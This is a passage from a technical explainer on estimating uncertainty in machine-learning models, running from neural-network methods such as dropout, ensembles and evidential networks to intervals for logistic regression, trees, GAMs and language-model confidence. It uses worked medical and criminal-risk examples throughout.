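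*Monte Carlo dropout* is easy to add because many developers already use dropout in training. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step, so that no part of the network relies too heavily on another. Developers normally switch it off for predictions. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running each case through the network S times (typically 20), and using the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than before, but each prediction takes S times as much. The S runs all use parts of the same network, so their errors are highly correlated. The variance also depends on the dropout rate, which developers generally choose to prevent overfitting rather than to estimate uncertainty. A variant, *concrete dropout*, learns the rate for each layer during training.

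A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks, often five, that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The different starts usually lead to different solutions, which variational inference and dropout fail to cover. If network m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ²_m for a numerical outcome, and μ̄ is the average of the M means, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σ²_m + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)².

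If three networks predict hospital stays of 5, 6 and 7 days, each with a variance of 16, the mean of their variances (16) estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of their predictions (0.67) estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation and storage as a single network. Five is also a small sample for estimating a spread. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a standard deviation based on S independent draws as roughly 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is 35% for five networks and 16% for 20 dropout runs. Ensembles can also do badly when data are scarce. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that on one small set of molecules, an ensemble's prediction error was 69% higher than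 that of a single network of another type. And because all members are trained on the same data, they can all give the same wrong answer.

### Getting uncertainty from one network

*Distance-aware networks* measure how far a case lies from the training data. One type learns a central point e_c for each class in the space of the network's internal features f(x), and scores the class by

exp(−‖f(x) − e_c‖² / 2σ²).

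A case one σ from the centre scores 0.61, and a case three σ away scores 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to one, so the carpet can score close to zero for both skin diseases. Another type, SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch or squash distances and ends in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises away from its training points. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods, about equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with roughly the computation of one run. The weakness is that the network's features may place an unfamiliar case next to familiar ones, in which case the distance is small and gives no warning.

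*Evidential networks* output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. With K classes and evidence e_k ≥ 0, the network sets α_k = e_k + 1, and then

p_k = α_k / Σ_j α_j, uncertainty = K / Σ_j α_j.

If two classes have evidence of 1 each, both probabilities are 50% and the uncertainty is 2/4 = 0.5. If the evidence is 100 each, the probabilities are still 50% but the uncertainty is only 0.01. In principle, this distinguishes the Swahili word from the coin toss in a single run. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible set of class probabilities and narrows as the evidence grows.

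An evidential network learns its distribution over probabilities from outcomes, but outcomes do not show how wide that distribution should be. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) recounts a proof that the distributions which minimise evidential losses put all their weight on a single point. If the loss is an average over the distribution, it cannot be lower than its value at the single best probability, so moving all the weight there never increases it. An evidential network that minimised its loss perfectly would therefore report no epistemic uncertainty, however little data it had.

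The published reply accepts the proof and makes a weaker claim, that practitioners should use evidential networks as a helpful heuristic and not as an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* follows this advice. It stops training before the distribution collapses and adds a term to the loss that rewards spread. This may produce a useful warning signal, but the signal's size depends on when training stops and how heavily the added term is weighted, both of which the developers choose. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a separate fault and offers a way to fix it. Where a network's evidence is zero, the training signal also vanishes, so the network cannot learn from cases on which it most needs correction.

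A network can also have an extra output, or *head*, for the size of its errors. Winovich, Daneker and colleagues (2025), in *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations*, train one network to output both a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ, using the loss

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²).

If a prediction of hospital stay is wrong by three days, the loss, ignoring a constant, is 4.5 for σ = 1, 1.6 for σ = 3 and 2.3 for σ = 10. The network minimizes its loss by matching σ to its typical error on similar cases. Predicting σ takes very little extra computation, but Winovich and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Far from the training data, the network has no errors to learn from, so σ is an extrapolation like any other output.

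A *quantile head* outputs a limit directly. If it is trained to predict q, the 95th percentile of hospital stays, each stay longer than q adds 0.95 to the loss per day of difference, and each shorter stay adds 0.05 per day. Raising q by a day therefore lowers the loss by 0.95 for each longer stay and raises it by 0.05 for each shorter one, so the loss is lowest when 95% of stays are shorter than q. Adding a second head for the 5th percentile gives a 90% interval. Quantile heads have the same weakness as variance heads where there is no data.

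Finally, a head can be trained to predict the network's loss on each case. If a network gives a patient a 90% risk, that probability already implies an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a loss head can beat this estimate only if the network is miscalibrated in some identifiable group of cases. For example, if the true risk among such patients over 80 is 60%, their expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. A head that correctly predicts 0.33 for this group shows that the 90% is wrong, and the developers could then correct the prediction itself. A loss head may still help a hospital that bought its network from elsewhere if the hospital has information that the supplier lacked, such as doctors' notes.

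### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Several of these methods produce a set of predictions for one case, and a standard formula divides their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. It uses *entropy*, which for probabilities p_k is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has 100% and 1 bit when two classes have 50% each. If p_mk is the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄_k is the average over the M members, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

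H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ p̄_k.

Subtracting the average entropy of the members, (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), leaves

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log₂ (p_mk / p̄_k).

This remainder is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the average prediction. It is zero if the members agree and positive otherwise. Researchers usually interpret average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains disagreement as how much uncertainty about the outcome would fall if someone learned the model's right parameters.

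| Member A | Member B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 100% / 0% | 90% / 10% | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |

The first two rows both have an average prediction of 50%, but disagreement accounts for more than half of the uncertainty in the first row and none in the second.

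*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem that appears in the third row. Disagreement makes up only 18% of the total uncertainty, and no other pair of predictions with the same total would give it a larger share. When two confident members differ slightly, the formula always counts most of the uncertainty as noise, whatever its real source. With M members, this kind of restriction applies where the average entropy is at most 1/M bits. For five members the limit is 0.2 bits, which corresponds to each member giving about 97% probability to one class, so the restriction affects many ordinary confident predictions. The full description of the restricted region is proved for two classes and remains a conjecture for more.

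Larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes more of their predictions into the restricted region. Christensen and colleagues trained image networks with between 4 and 41 million parameters, leaving three classes out of the training data to serve as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, disagreement's share of the total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Average entropy, which is supposed to measure the aleatoric part, was often better than disagreement at identifying the unfamiliar classes. Adding ensemble members raised disagreement's share again. The formula is one possible cause of the falling share. Another proposed cause is that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside it, so separately trained wide networks disagree less.

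Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also correlated. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.88 between them in a 2024 benchmark on CIFAR-10, and took this as a sign that both measure the same thing. That inference is weaker than it looks. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) that a network may make most of its avoidable errors on cases that are also ambiguous, and then accurate estimates should be correlated. The correlation also seems to depend on how the network was trained. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

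Some critics reject the formula itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to have and this one lacks, including that it should be highest under complete ignorance. If every probability between 0 and 100% is equally plausible, the disagreement is 0.28 bits. If half the members give 100% and the other half 0%, it is 1 bit, even though these members have narrowed the possibilities down to two. The same paper cites evidence that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance once the data contain a realistic amount of noise. It recommends splitting the variance of each class instead:

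total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

For the first row of the table, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. According to the paper, the variance split avoids the listed faults, but at least in this example it does not. The variance of p is 0.08 when every probability is equally plausible and 0.25 when the members are divided between predictions of 0% and 100%.

Paplhám and colleagues suggest judging an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by how well it serves the decision it is meant to inform. They used images that many people had labelled, and took the spread of labels to approximate the true probabilities. This let them calculate each network's *regret*, the part of its expected error that the best possible predictor would have avoided. They then ranked fourteen methods on finding high-regret cases, recognising unfamiliar inputs, choosing which cases to label next, and choosing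 which predictions to withhold. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

Part of the reason is that the tasks have different ideal solutions. If A is the true aleatoric part of the expected error and E is the regret, the best rule for withholding predictions accepts a case when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold and λ lies between ½ and 1. Someone who wants as few errors as possible should set λ to ½ and look at the total, in which case the split is unnecessary. At λ = 1 only avoidable error counts. Recognising unfamiliar inputs depends on neither part, but on how much more common an input is in the unfamiliar data than in the familiar data. A hospital that only wants to know which predictions to send to a doctor can therefore ignore much of the dispute about the split, while one deciding where to collect more data cannot.

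### How the methods compare

A 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles generally did better than dropout under distribution shift, a ranking that many people still assume. It also found that a network could still be confidently wrong after recalibration on the original data. In later work, as Gillis and Trappenberg summarise it, ensembles still lead, but their advantage narrows when the single networks are properly calibrated, and methods that need less computation can recover much of it.

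*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the 2019 protocol with CIFAR-10, testing on ordinary images, heavily corrupted ones and photographs of house numbers. Ensembles still did best on all three. Dropout improved on a single network, but its accuracy fell from 94% on the ordinary images to 58% on the corrupted ones, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 2 to 25 percentage points. The paper also tested *BatchEnsemble*, whose members share most of their weights to save memory. It performed worse than a deep ensemble, and its members were nearly identical.

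The ranking of methods is less clear on tabular data, which matters more for the choice between a black box and a GAM. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble did best on the Adult dataset, both before and after a shift in the data, although its measured epistemic uncertainty there was well below that of a deep ensemble. On a breast cancer dataset, the deep ensemble was slightly less accurate than a single network. These datasets are few and mostly small, but the results are a reason not to assume that a ranking on photographs also holds for tabular data.

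The comparison by Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA is useful because it tests the same uncertainty estimates in several ways. Their networks predict the results of slow physics simulations. In the main experiment, the networks learned the air pressure and friction on the surface of cars with sloping "fastback" rears, then made predictions for new fastbacks and two other body styles. The three methods were a network ending in a Gaussian process, a network using concrete dropout with 20 runs, and an ensemble of five networks.

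| Test | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| The same after rescaling | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty with error, fastbacks | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| AUC for recognising notchbacks | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| AUC for recognising estate cars | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Growth of pressure error on estate cars | 24% | 18% | 35% |
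| Growth of stated pressure uncertainty | 4% | 3% | 11% |

Dropout and the ensemble had poor coverage because their uncertainty estimates included only the disagreement among their predictions. The Gaussian process network also learned a variance for its remaining errors, which supplied most of its interval width. Its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. Multiplying the uncertainty estimates by constants fitted on 100 other fastbacks brought the coverage of all three methods close to 95%.

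Rescaling could not help with the last two rows of the table. On estate cars, the errors grew much more than the stated uncertainty for all three methods, and multiplying the uncertainty by a constant does not change that mismatch. Notchbacks, which look more like fastbacks than estate cars do, were almost impossible to recognise from the uncertainty. The largest gap came in a second experiment on aircraft wings, where the Gaussian process network's typical error at angles outside the training range was 4.7 times its rescaled standard deviation, compared with 2.0 times for dropout. Part of dropout's apparent advantage was that its predictions were already poor within the training range and had less room to get worse.

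In a third experiment, on car crashes, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large on two of the seven test designs as on the other five, yet its stated uncertainty was the same for both groups. Seven designs are too few for a general conclusion, but good average coverage can hide this kind of failure.

In these experiments, the "aleatoric" variance measured how badly the network fitted the simulation, and a better network might reduce it. A simulation gives the same result every time someone runs it with the same inputs, so the variance head had no noise to learn. A hospital that sees a large "aleatoric" variance should therefore not assume that it cannot be reduced.

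### Confidence in language models

A large language model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It draws each token from a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so the probability of an answer is

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

If a hospital asks a language model whether a letter mentions a fall and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer, it can compare the probabilities of these two tokens and treat the model as an ordinary classifier. This requires access to the probabilities, which the supplier may not provide.

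Confidence is harder to estimate for longer answers, because the product of the token probabilities depends on the wording as well as the content. A model asked which drug caused a reaction might give 50% to "Penicillin" and 40% to "It was penicillin", so neither answer scores above 50% even though the model puts 90% on penicillin. Length also lowers the product, since twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each give 36%. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but not for wording. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the final answer can have a probability close to 100% because the preceding text already contains it.

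*Semantic entropy* deals with wording by comparing meanings. The user asks the same question several times, with the random choice of tokens switched on, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The entropy of the groups is the measure of uncertainty. Suppose six of ten answers blame penicillin, three blame ibuprofen and one blames aspirin. Then

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits.

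If all ten blamed penicillin in ten different phrasings, counting phrasings would give 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all ten answers, which also gives a semantic entropy of zero. Entropy can also be high without any error, because a question such as "name a side effect of this drug" has many correct answers. Unlike the predictions of a deep ensemble, the ten answers all come from one set of weights, so their spread estimates that model's own entropy rather than the disagreement between models. To measure disagreement, developers have to vary the weights. *Evidential Transformation Network* did this for language models by using dropout in the small sets of extra weights added for fine-tuning and running each case 20 times.

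The third option is to ask the model how confident it is. Its reply, such as "90%", is generated like any other text, and training to predict the next word does not by itself ensure that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Developers can train the model to state accurate confidence by giving it a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. A reward of one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know" instead encourages guessing, because a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

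Users can check the calibration of a language model's stated confidence as they would for any other probability. They can also train a small model to predict when the language model will be wrong. For yes-or-no classification, the result from Gollakota and colleagues also implies that the small model will improve on the language model's probabilities only if it finds a group of texts where those probabilities are miscalibrated, or has information that the language model was not given.

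### What each method needs, detects and misses

| Method | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | Only the trained network | Close calls among familiar cases | Cases far from the training data |
| Variational inference | Special training, twice the parameters, many runs per prediction | Doubt about the weights near one solution | Other solutions that fit equally well |
| Last-layer Laplace | A trained network and its training data | Doubt about the last layer | Faults in the features from earlier layers |
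| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout layers, about 20 runs per prediction | Disagreement among thinned copies of a network | Errors the copies share |
| Deep ensemble | About five networks to train, store and run | Disagreement among separate solutions | Errors all members share |
| Distance-aware network | Special layers and training, usually one run | Cases far from the training data in feature space | Unfamiliar cases with familiar features |
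| Evidential network | A special output and loss, one run | Weak evidence, as a rough warning | The true amount of epistemic uncertainty |
| Variance or quantile head | An extra output and loss, one run | Types of case with large errors in training | Lack of data |
| Loss-predicting head | Cases with known outcomes, preferably with new information | Groups with wrong probabilities | Groups absent from those cases |
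| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | Doubt about the next word | Confident errors, equivalent wordings |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers and a model to compare them | Answers that change between attempts | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Stated confidence | One extra question | Doubt that training has linked to accuracy | Errors the model states with confidence |

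## Estimating uncertainty in interpretable models

A logistic regression with ten coefficients or a tree with twelve leaves is small enough, unlike a deep network, that standard statistical formulas can produce uncertainty intervals for it. These intervals take little computation and a person can check them by hand, but they leave out several kinds of error.

### Logistic regression and scoring systems

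Software that fits a logistic regression estimates the coefficients β and also their *covariance matrix* Σ, which records how uncertain each coefficient is and how their errors are related. It comes from the curvature of the loss, as in the Laplace approximation for networks, but ten coefficients need only 100 entries, so there is no need to simplify it. For a patient with inputs x, the log-odds are xᵀβ and their variance is

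v = xᵀΣx.

The 95% interval for the log-odds is xᵀβ ± 1.96√v. Converting both ends to probabilities gives the interval for the patient's risk.

Suppose a hospital predicts readmission from age alone, and the log-odds are −1 plus 0.4 for every decade over 50. The standard errors are 0.15 for the constant and 0.10 for the slope, and the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. At age 70, the variance of the estimated log-odds is 0.15² + 2² × 0.10² = 0.0625. The table also includes a patient whose age a clerk mistyped as 150.

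| Age | Log-odds | Standard error | Risk | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.0 | 0.15 | 27% | 22% to 33% | 226 |
| 70 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 45% | 33% to 57% | 65 |
| 150 | 3.0 | 1.01 | 95% | 73% to 99% | 22 |

The last column uses an idea from *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023). The column shows how many patients with identical inputs a doctor would need to estimate the risk with the same uncertainty by counting their outcomes. For a risk p, this number is approximately 1 / (p(1 − p)v). A doctor may find "as reliable as a count of 65 similar patients" easier to understand than a standard error.

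Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, suggest that a model could give no prediction when this number is below 10. The 150-year-old's number is 22, so he would still get a prediction, although no hospital has treated anyone that old. The formula assumes that risk rises along the same straight line for another eighty years, so all the real patients count as evidence about him.

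Analysts calculate the interval on the log-odds scale because a symmetric interval around a small probability can go below zero. If the risk is 2% and the log-odds have a standard error of 0.6, an interval calculated directly on the probability runs from −0.3% to 4.3%, while one calculated on the log-odds and converted back to a probability runs from 0.6% to 6.2%. *A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction* (2026) uses the same transformation for a more complicated model of who attends breast cancer screening.

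Scoring systems have no ready-made covariance matrix, because an algorithm or a committee chose their whole-number points. An analyst can instead treat the points as fixed and count outcomes among new patients with each total. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) mention a study of CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score for stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The estimated risk was 9.6% at 7 points but 6.7% at 8 points. They interpret this drop as a sign that adding up points is the wrong kind of model. It could also be due to chance if few patients scored that high, and an interval for each total would help distinguish these explanations.

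A Bayesian fit averages the risk over all plausible coefficients, as in the biopsy example, and it helps most when data are scarce. If all six patients with a rare mutation relapsed, an ordinary logistic regression would keep increasing the mutation's coefficient without limit, and its standard error would be meaningless. A prior that assigns low probability to enormous effects keeps the coefficient finite. The result depends on the prior, especially for the mutation, because six patients are too few to outweigh it.

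### Trees and rule lists

A tree's probability for a leaf is the share p̂ of positive cases among the n cases that reach it. The *Wilson interval* for this share is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 60 of 100 cases are positive, the centre is (0.6 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.596 and the interval extends 0.094 to either side, from about 0.50 to 0.69.

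The Wilson interval contains every true share for which the observed 60% would lie within 1.96 standard errors. Its endpoints here are 50.2% and 69.1%. The standard error would be 5.0 percentage points at the lower endpoint and 4.6 at the upper, so 60% is 1.96 standard errors from each. The simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives almost the same answer here, but it fails in small leaves. For a leaf with ten cases and no positives, it gives 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. Pollack and colleagues attach Wilson intervals to their kidney rules.

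A leaf's confidence interval must be computed from cases that were not used to grow the tree. Suppose 40 clinics each have 100 patients, and every patient has a 50% chance of a positive outcome. On average, the clinic with the most positive outcomes will have about 61. A tree-growing algorithm splits the data on such differences, so this clinic may get its own leaf. The Wilson interval for 61 out of 100 runs from 51% to 70%, which excludes the true value of 50%. The clinic's next 100 patients would have about 50 positive outcomes, and an interval computed from them would usually include 50%.

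Setting cases aside to estimate the intervals leaves fewer for growing the tree. Many may be needed, because an interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases in the leaf. Narrowing one leaf's interval from 0.50–0.69 to 0.55–0.65 takes 400 cases in that leaf alone.

Letham and colleagues took a different approach with *Bayesian Rule Lists*, which treat the list itself as uncertain. Their data covered 12,586 American patients with an irregular heartbeat, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year. An algorithm first collected every condition, or pair of conditions, that was common enough in the data, about 2,200 in all. The prior favoured lists of around three rules with one condition each. Then

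P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list),

and a random search moved, added and removed rules so that it visited lists roughly in proportion to this probability. From the lists it visited, the method presents a single one of typical length.

In a rule list, the prior adds two imaginary cases to each rule, one positive and one negative. The risk for a rule with 60 positives and 40 negatives therefore has a Beta(61, 41) distribution, the middle 95% of which runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. In the stroke data, the first rule gave patients over 60 with paralysis on one side an estimated risk of 58.9% (53.8% to 63.8%). Patients over 70 whom no earlier rule covered had an estimated risk of 8.7% (7.9% to 9.6%).

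These intervals treat the chosen list as fixed, and they use counts from the same patients who were used to choose it. Averaging over all the lists from the search accounts for uncertainty about the rules, and it also raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775, matching a random forest. But nobody can read an average of thousands of lists, so accounting for the full uncertainty here means losing the interpretability that was the reason for using a list.

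### Bands around the curves of a GAM

A GAM usually builds each curve from a fixed set of simple functions, as Doohan and colleagues explain:

f(age) = c₁b₁(age) + c₂b₂(age) + … + c_P b_P(age).

The fit estimates the weights c, with a penalty for rough curves. The model is a logistic regression with more columns, so the same covariance formula gives a standard error for the curve at every age. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior that favours smooth curves, and the curve plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% *credible band*. The 95% usually applies to each age separately, so the probability that the band contains the entire curve is lower.

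Simply adding the bands of separate curves does not give a correct interval for the prediction. Suppose a model uses both age and years since diagnosis, and older patients were mostly diagnosed earlier. The data may then determine the sum of the two curves well but not how to divide it between them. If each curve has a standard error of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of −0.9, the sum has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.22. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.71. The wide bands still matter to an auditor because they are a reason not to read too much into either curve.

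An Explainable Boosting Machine builds its curves from thousands of small trees, so no simple formula gives their uncertainty. The InterpretML software instead fits the model several times (16 by default, according to its current documentation), each time on a random 85% of the training cases. It then averages the curves and draws their standard deviation as error bars. In an example from InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, the error bars on an income model grow beyond age 70, where there are few people in the data.

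The developers call the bars "rough estimates", and readers can easily mistake them for more precise measures. Each bar shows one standard deviation, which is narrower than a 95% interval. The fits also share most of their data, so they vary less than fits to fresh samples would. For a simple average, the standard deviation across random 85% subsamples is only √(0.15/0.85) = 0.42 standard errors, so a range of one such standard deviation on either side of the estimate would contain the true average about a third of the time. The exact figure will differ for an EBM, but its bars are affected by the same overlap. The bars also omit noise in the outcomes, errors that every refit shares, and any pairwise interaction that the model leaves out.

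Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, change the fitting method so that a formula becomes possible. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the curve. Their method takes a moving average, so that in round b

new curve = (b − 1)/b × old curve + λ/b × new tree,

where λ is a learning rate. The curve settles toward a limit whose errors follow a bell curve in large samples, and this gives each curve a standard error without any refitting. The proof requires the shape of each tree to be independent of the values in its leaves. One way to achieve this is to refit the leaf values on held-out cases, for the same reason that a single tree needs fresh counts.

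In simulations with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 variables, Fang and colleagues' 95% intervals covered about 95% of the targets, while intervals from 250 refits of an ordinary explainable boosting machine (EBM) covered between 29% and 51%. That comparison may be unfair to the refits, because the targets may have been individual outcomes, which the refit intervals were not designed to cover. With five variables, the EBM's typical error was 0.51 and its intervals extended only 0.19 to either side, which would give about 29% coverage if the errors were bell-shaped. The errors also rise slowly with the number of variables, as they would if most of the error came from noise of about 0.5 in the outcomes.

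The new method also made larger errors than the ordinary EBM in these simulations (0.66 against 0.51 with five variables, and 1.00 against 0.58 with twenty), though the two were nearly equal on three of four real datasets. The theory applies to numerical outcomes, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so a hospital that wants intervals for an EBM classifier still has to refit it many times.

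A GAM can also use a Gaussian process for each curve. The prior sets how far a curve may stray from zero and how quickly it may bend. The data narrow the band where there are patients, and far from the data the band returns to the prior's width. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and everything else adds up to zero, the 150-year-old gets an interval from 12% to 88%, much wider than the straight line's 73% to 99%. A tree or an EBM would give him the same interval as the oldest real patients. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) favours Gaussian processes in medicine partly for their intervals.

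The drawback of a Gaussian process is that exact computation grows with the cube of the number of cases. Fang and colleagues face the same problem because the limit of their method is closely related to a Gaussian process. They solve it by sorting each variable's values into at most a few hundred bins, so that the computation needed for an interval no longer depends on the number of patients.

### The bootstrap

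The *bootstrap* works for any model, including those without a formula. The same method gave an interval for the difference between two AUCs, but here the analyst resamples the training cases instead of the test cases. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the patients. She refits the model to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting predictions for the new patient form the interval.

Each round has to repeat everything that depended on the data. If an algorithm selected eight variables out of fifty, it must repeat the selection in every round, and the same goes for choosing penalties and filling in missing values. An analyst who keeps the original eight variables and only re-estimates their coefficients will get an interval that is too narrow. If a thousand runs of an algorithm that searches for the best tree would take too long, she has to use fewer.

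Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk depends on the training sample by fitting the same kind of model to 100 different samples. The models estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant for 100 real patients from Leuven, Belgium. The middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training cases and 0.04 with 10,000. At a risk of 0.1, which surgeons commonly use as the threshold for referral, the same increase in training cases reduced the share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient from 6% to 1%. Tree-based models varied more than logistic regression and improved more slowly with additional data.

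### Disagreement among equally accurate models

The bootstrap repeats one team's method on different data. A second team might make other reasonable choices with the same data and get a model that is just as accurate but gives a patient a different risk. *Predictive multiplicity* is this kind of disagreement. Two models that are each right in 80% of cases can disagree on as many as 40% of them. For a single case x, one measure is the range

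max f(x) − min f(x)

over all models f in the Rashomon set, which appeared earlier as a reason to expect an accurate simple model.

Interpretable models have an advantage in estimating uncertainty. An algorithm can sometimes list every sufficiently small tree whose error is within a chosen tolerance, whereas an ensemble of five networks is a tiny sample of the networks that fit the data. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) mentions several recent methods for exploring such sets of trees. If all the listed trees rate a prisoner as low risk, his lawyer has a stronger argument than any one tree could provide. If the trees disagree, the court knows that the rating depends on which tree someone happened to choose.

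The range has no probability attached, and it depends on the tolerance. Allowing 2% more error than the best model will produce a wider range than allowing 1%, and no formula determines which tolerance is right. Even when the trees agree, they can be wrong, because they all learned from the same records and may share the same faults.

Barreñada and colleagues also varied the choices behind their model, combining 33 ways of modelling, six ways of measuring the tumour or handling missing data, and training patients from three hospitals. They used 100 samples for each of the 594 combinations, giving 59,400 models. Even with 10,000 training cases, the estimates for a patient spanned 0.39 on average, about ten times the span from sampling alone. For one patient they spanned 0.99. On average, 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about referral. The models' average AUC was still 0.92 to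 0.93, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed this variation.

These figures overstate pure predictive multiplicity. Some of the variation comes from real differences between hospitals, and the researchers did not limit the comparison to equally accurate models. The 10,000 cases were also synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients per hospital. On the other hand, every model used the same six variables, and letting teams choose their own would probably have widened the range. The logistic regressions showed the same pattern as the tree ensembles, so choosing an interpretable model does not prevent it.

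Barreñada and colleagues conclude that such a model should inform a conversation between doctor and patient but should not settle the decision. The model can still improve the average outcome for patients, even if another equally useful model would have led to different decisions for some of them.

### A group's risk and one member's risk

An interval can mislead when people apply it to an individual, as a dispute over violence risk scores shows. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, examine a table that critics of these scores published in 2007. It grouped 608 violent offenders by their score on one instrument. For the largest group, the table gave a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.44 for the group's risk and one of 0.03 to 0.91 for an individual's risk. The critics argued that intervals this wide made the scores virtually meaningless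 for individuals.

Both intervals come from Wilson's formula. Entering a share of 0.35 and n = 1 reproduces the second one. But this treats one offender as a sample of one in which 35% of a person reoffended, which is impossible. Imrey and Dawid reject the argument as a technical error but take no position on whether courts should use the scores.

The narrow interval doesn't describe an individual's risk either. A group's risk is the average of its members' risks, and the count of reoffenders cannot show how those risks are spread. About 35 in 100 people will reoffend whether everyone in the group has a 35% risk or 35 in 100 are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the average but would not distinguish these two cases. That requires measuring another variable and splitting the group by it.

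Whether each person has a single individual risk is also debatable. Imrey and Dawid describe a model in which every person has their own threshold for violence, which gives individual risk a meaning. Barreñada and colleagues deny that truly individual risks exist, because each person belongs to countless groups and every choice of variables places them in a different one. On either view, a leaf's interval describes the people in that leaf, and a judge needs a reason to think that the man in front of her is typical of them before she applies it to him.

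### Intervals that are too narrow

All the formulas assume that the model has the right form. The patients who react badly if they take exactly one of two drugs are an extreme case where it doesn't. A GAM with one curve per drug gives each of them a risk of about 50%. With 10,000 patients, the interval would run from about 48% to 52%, while the true risks are 0% and 100%. More data would narrow the interval further. The bootstrap doesn't help, because every refit has the same two flat curves. Comparing predictions with outcomes for each of the four drug combinations would expose the error, but somebody has to think of checking combinations.

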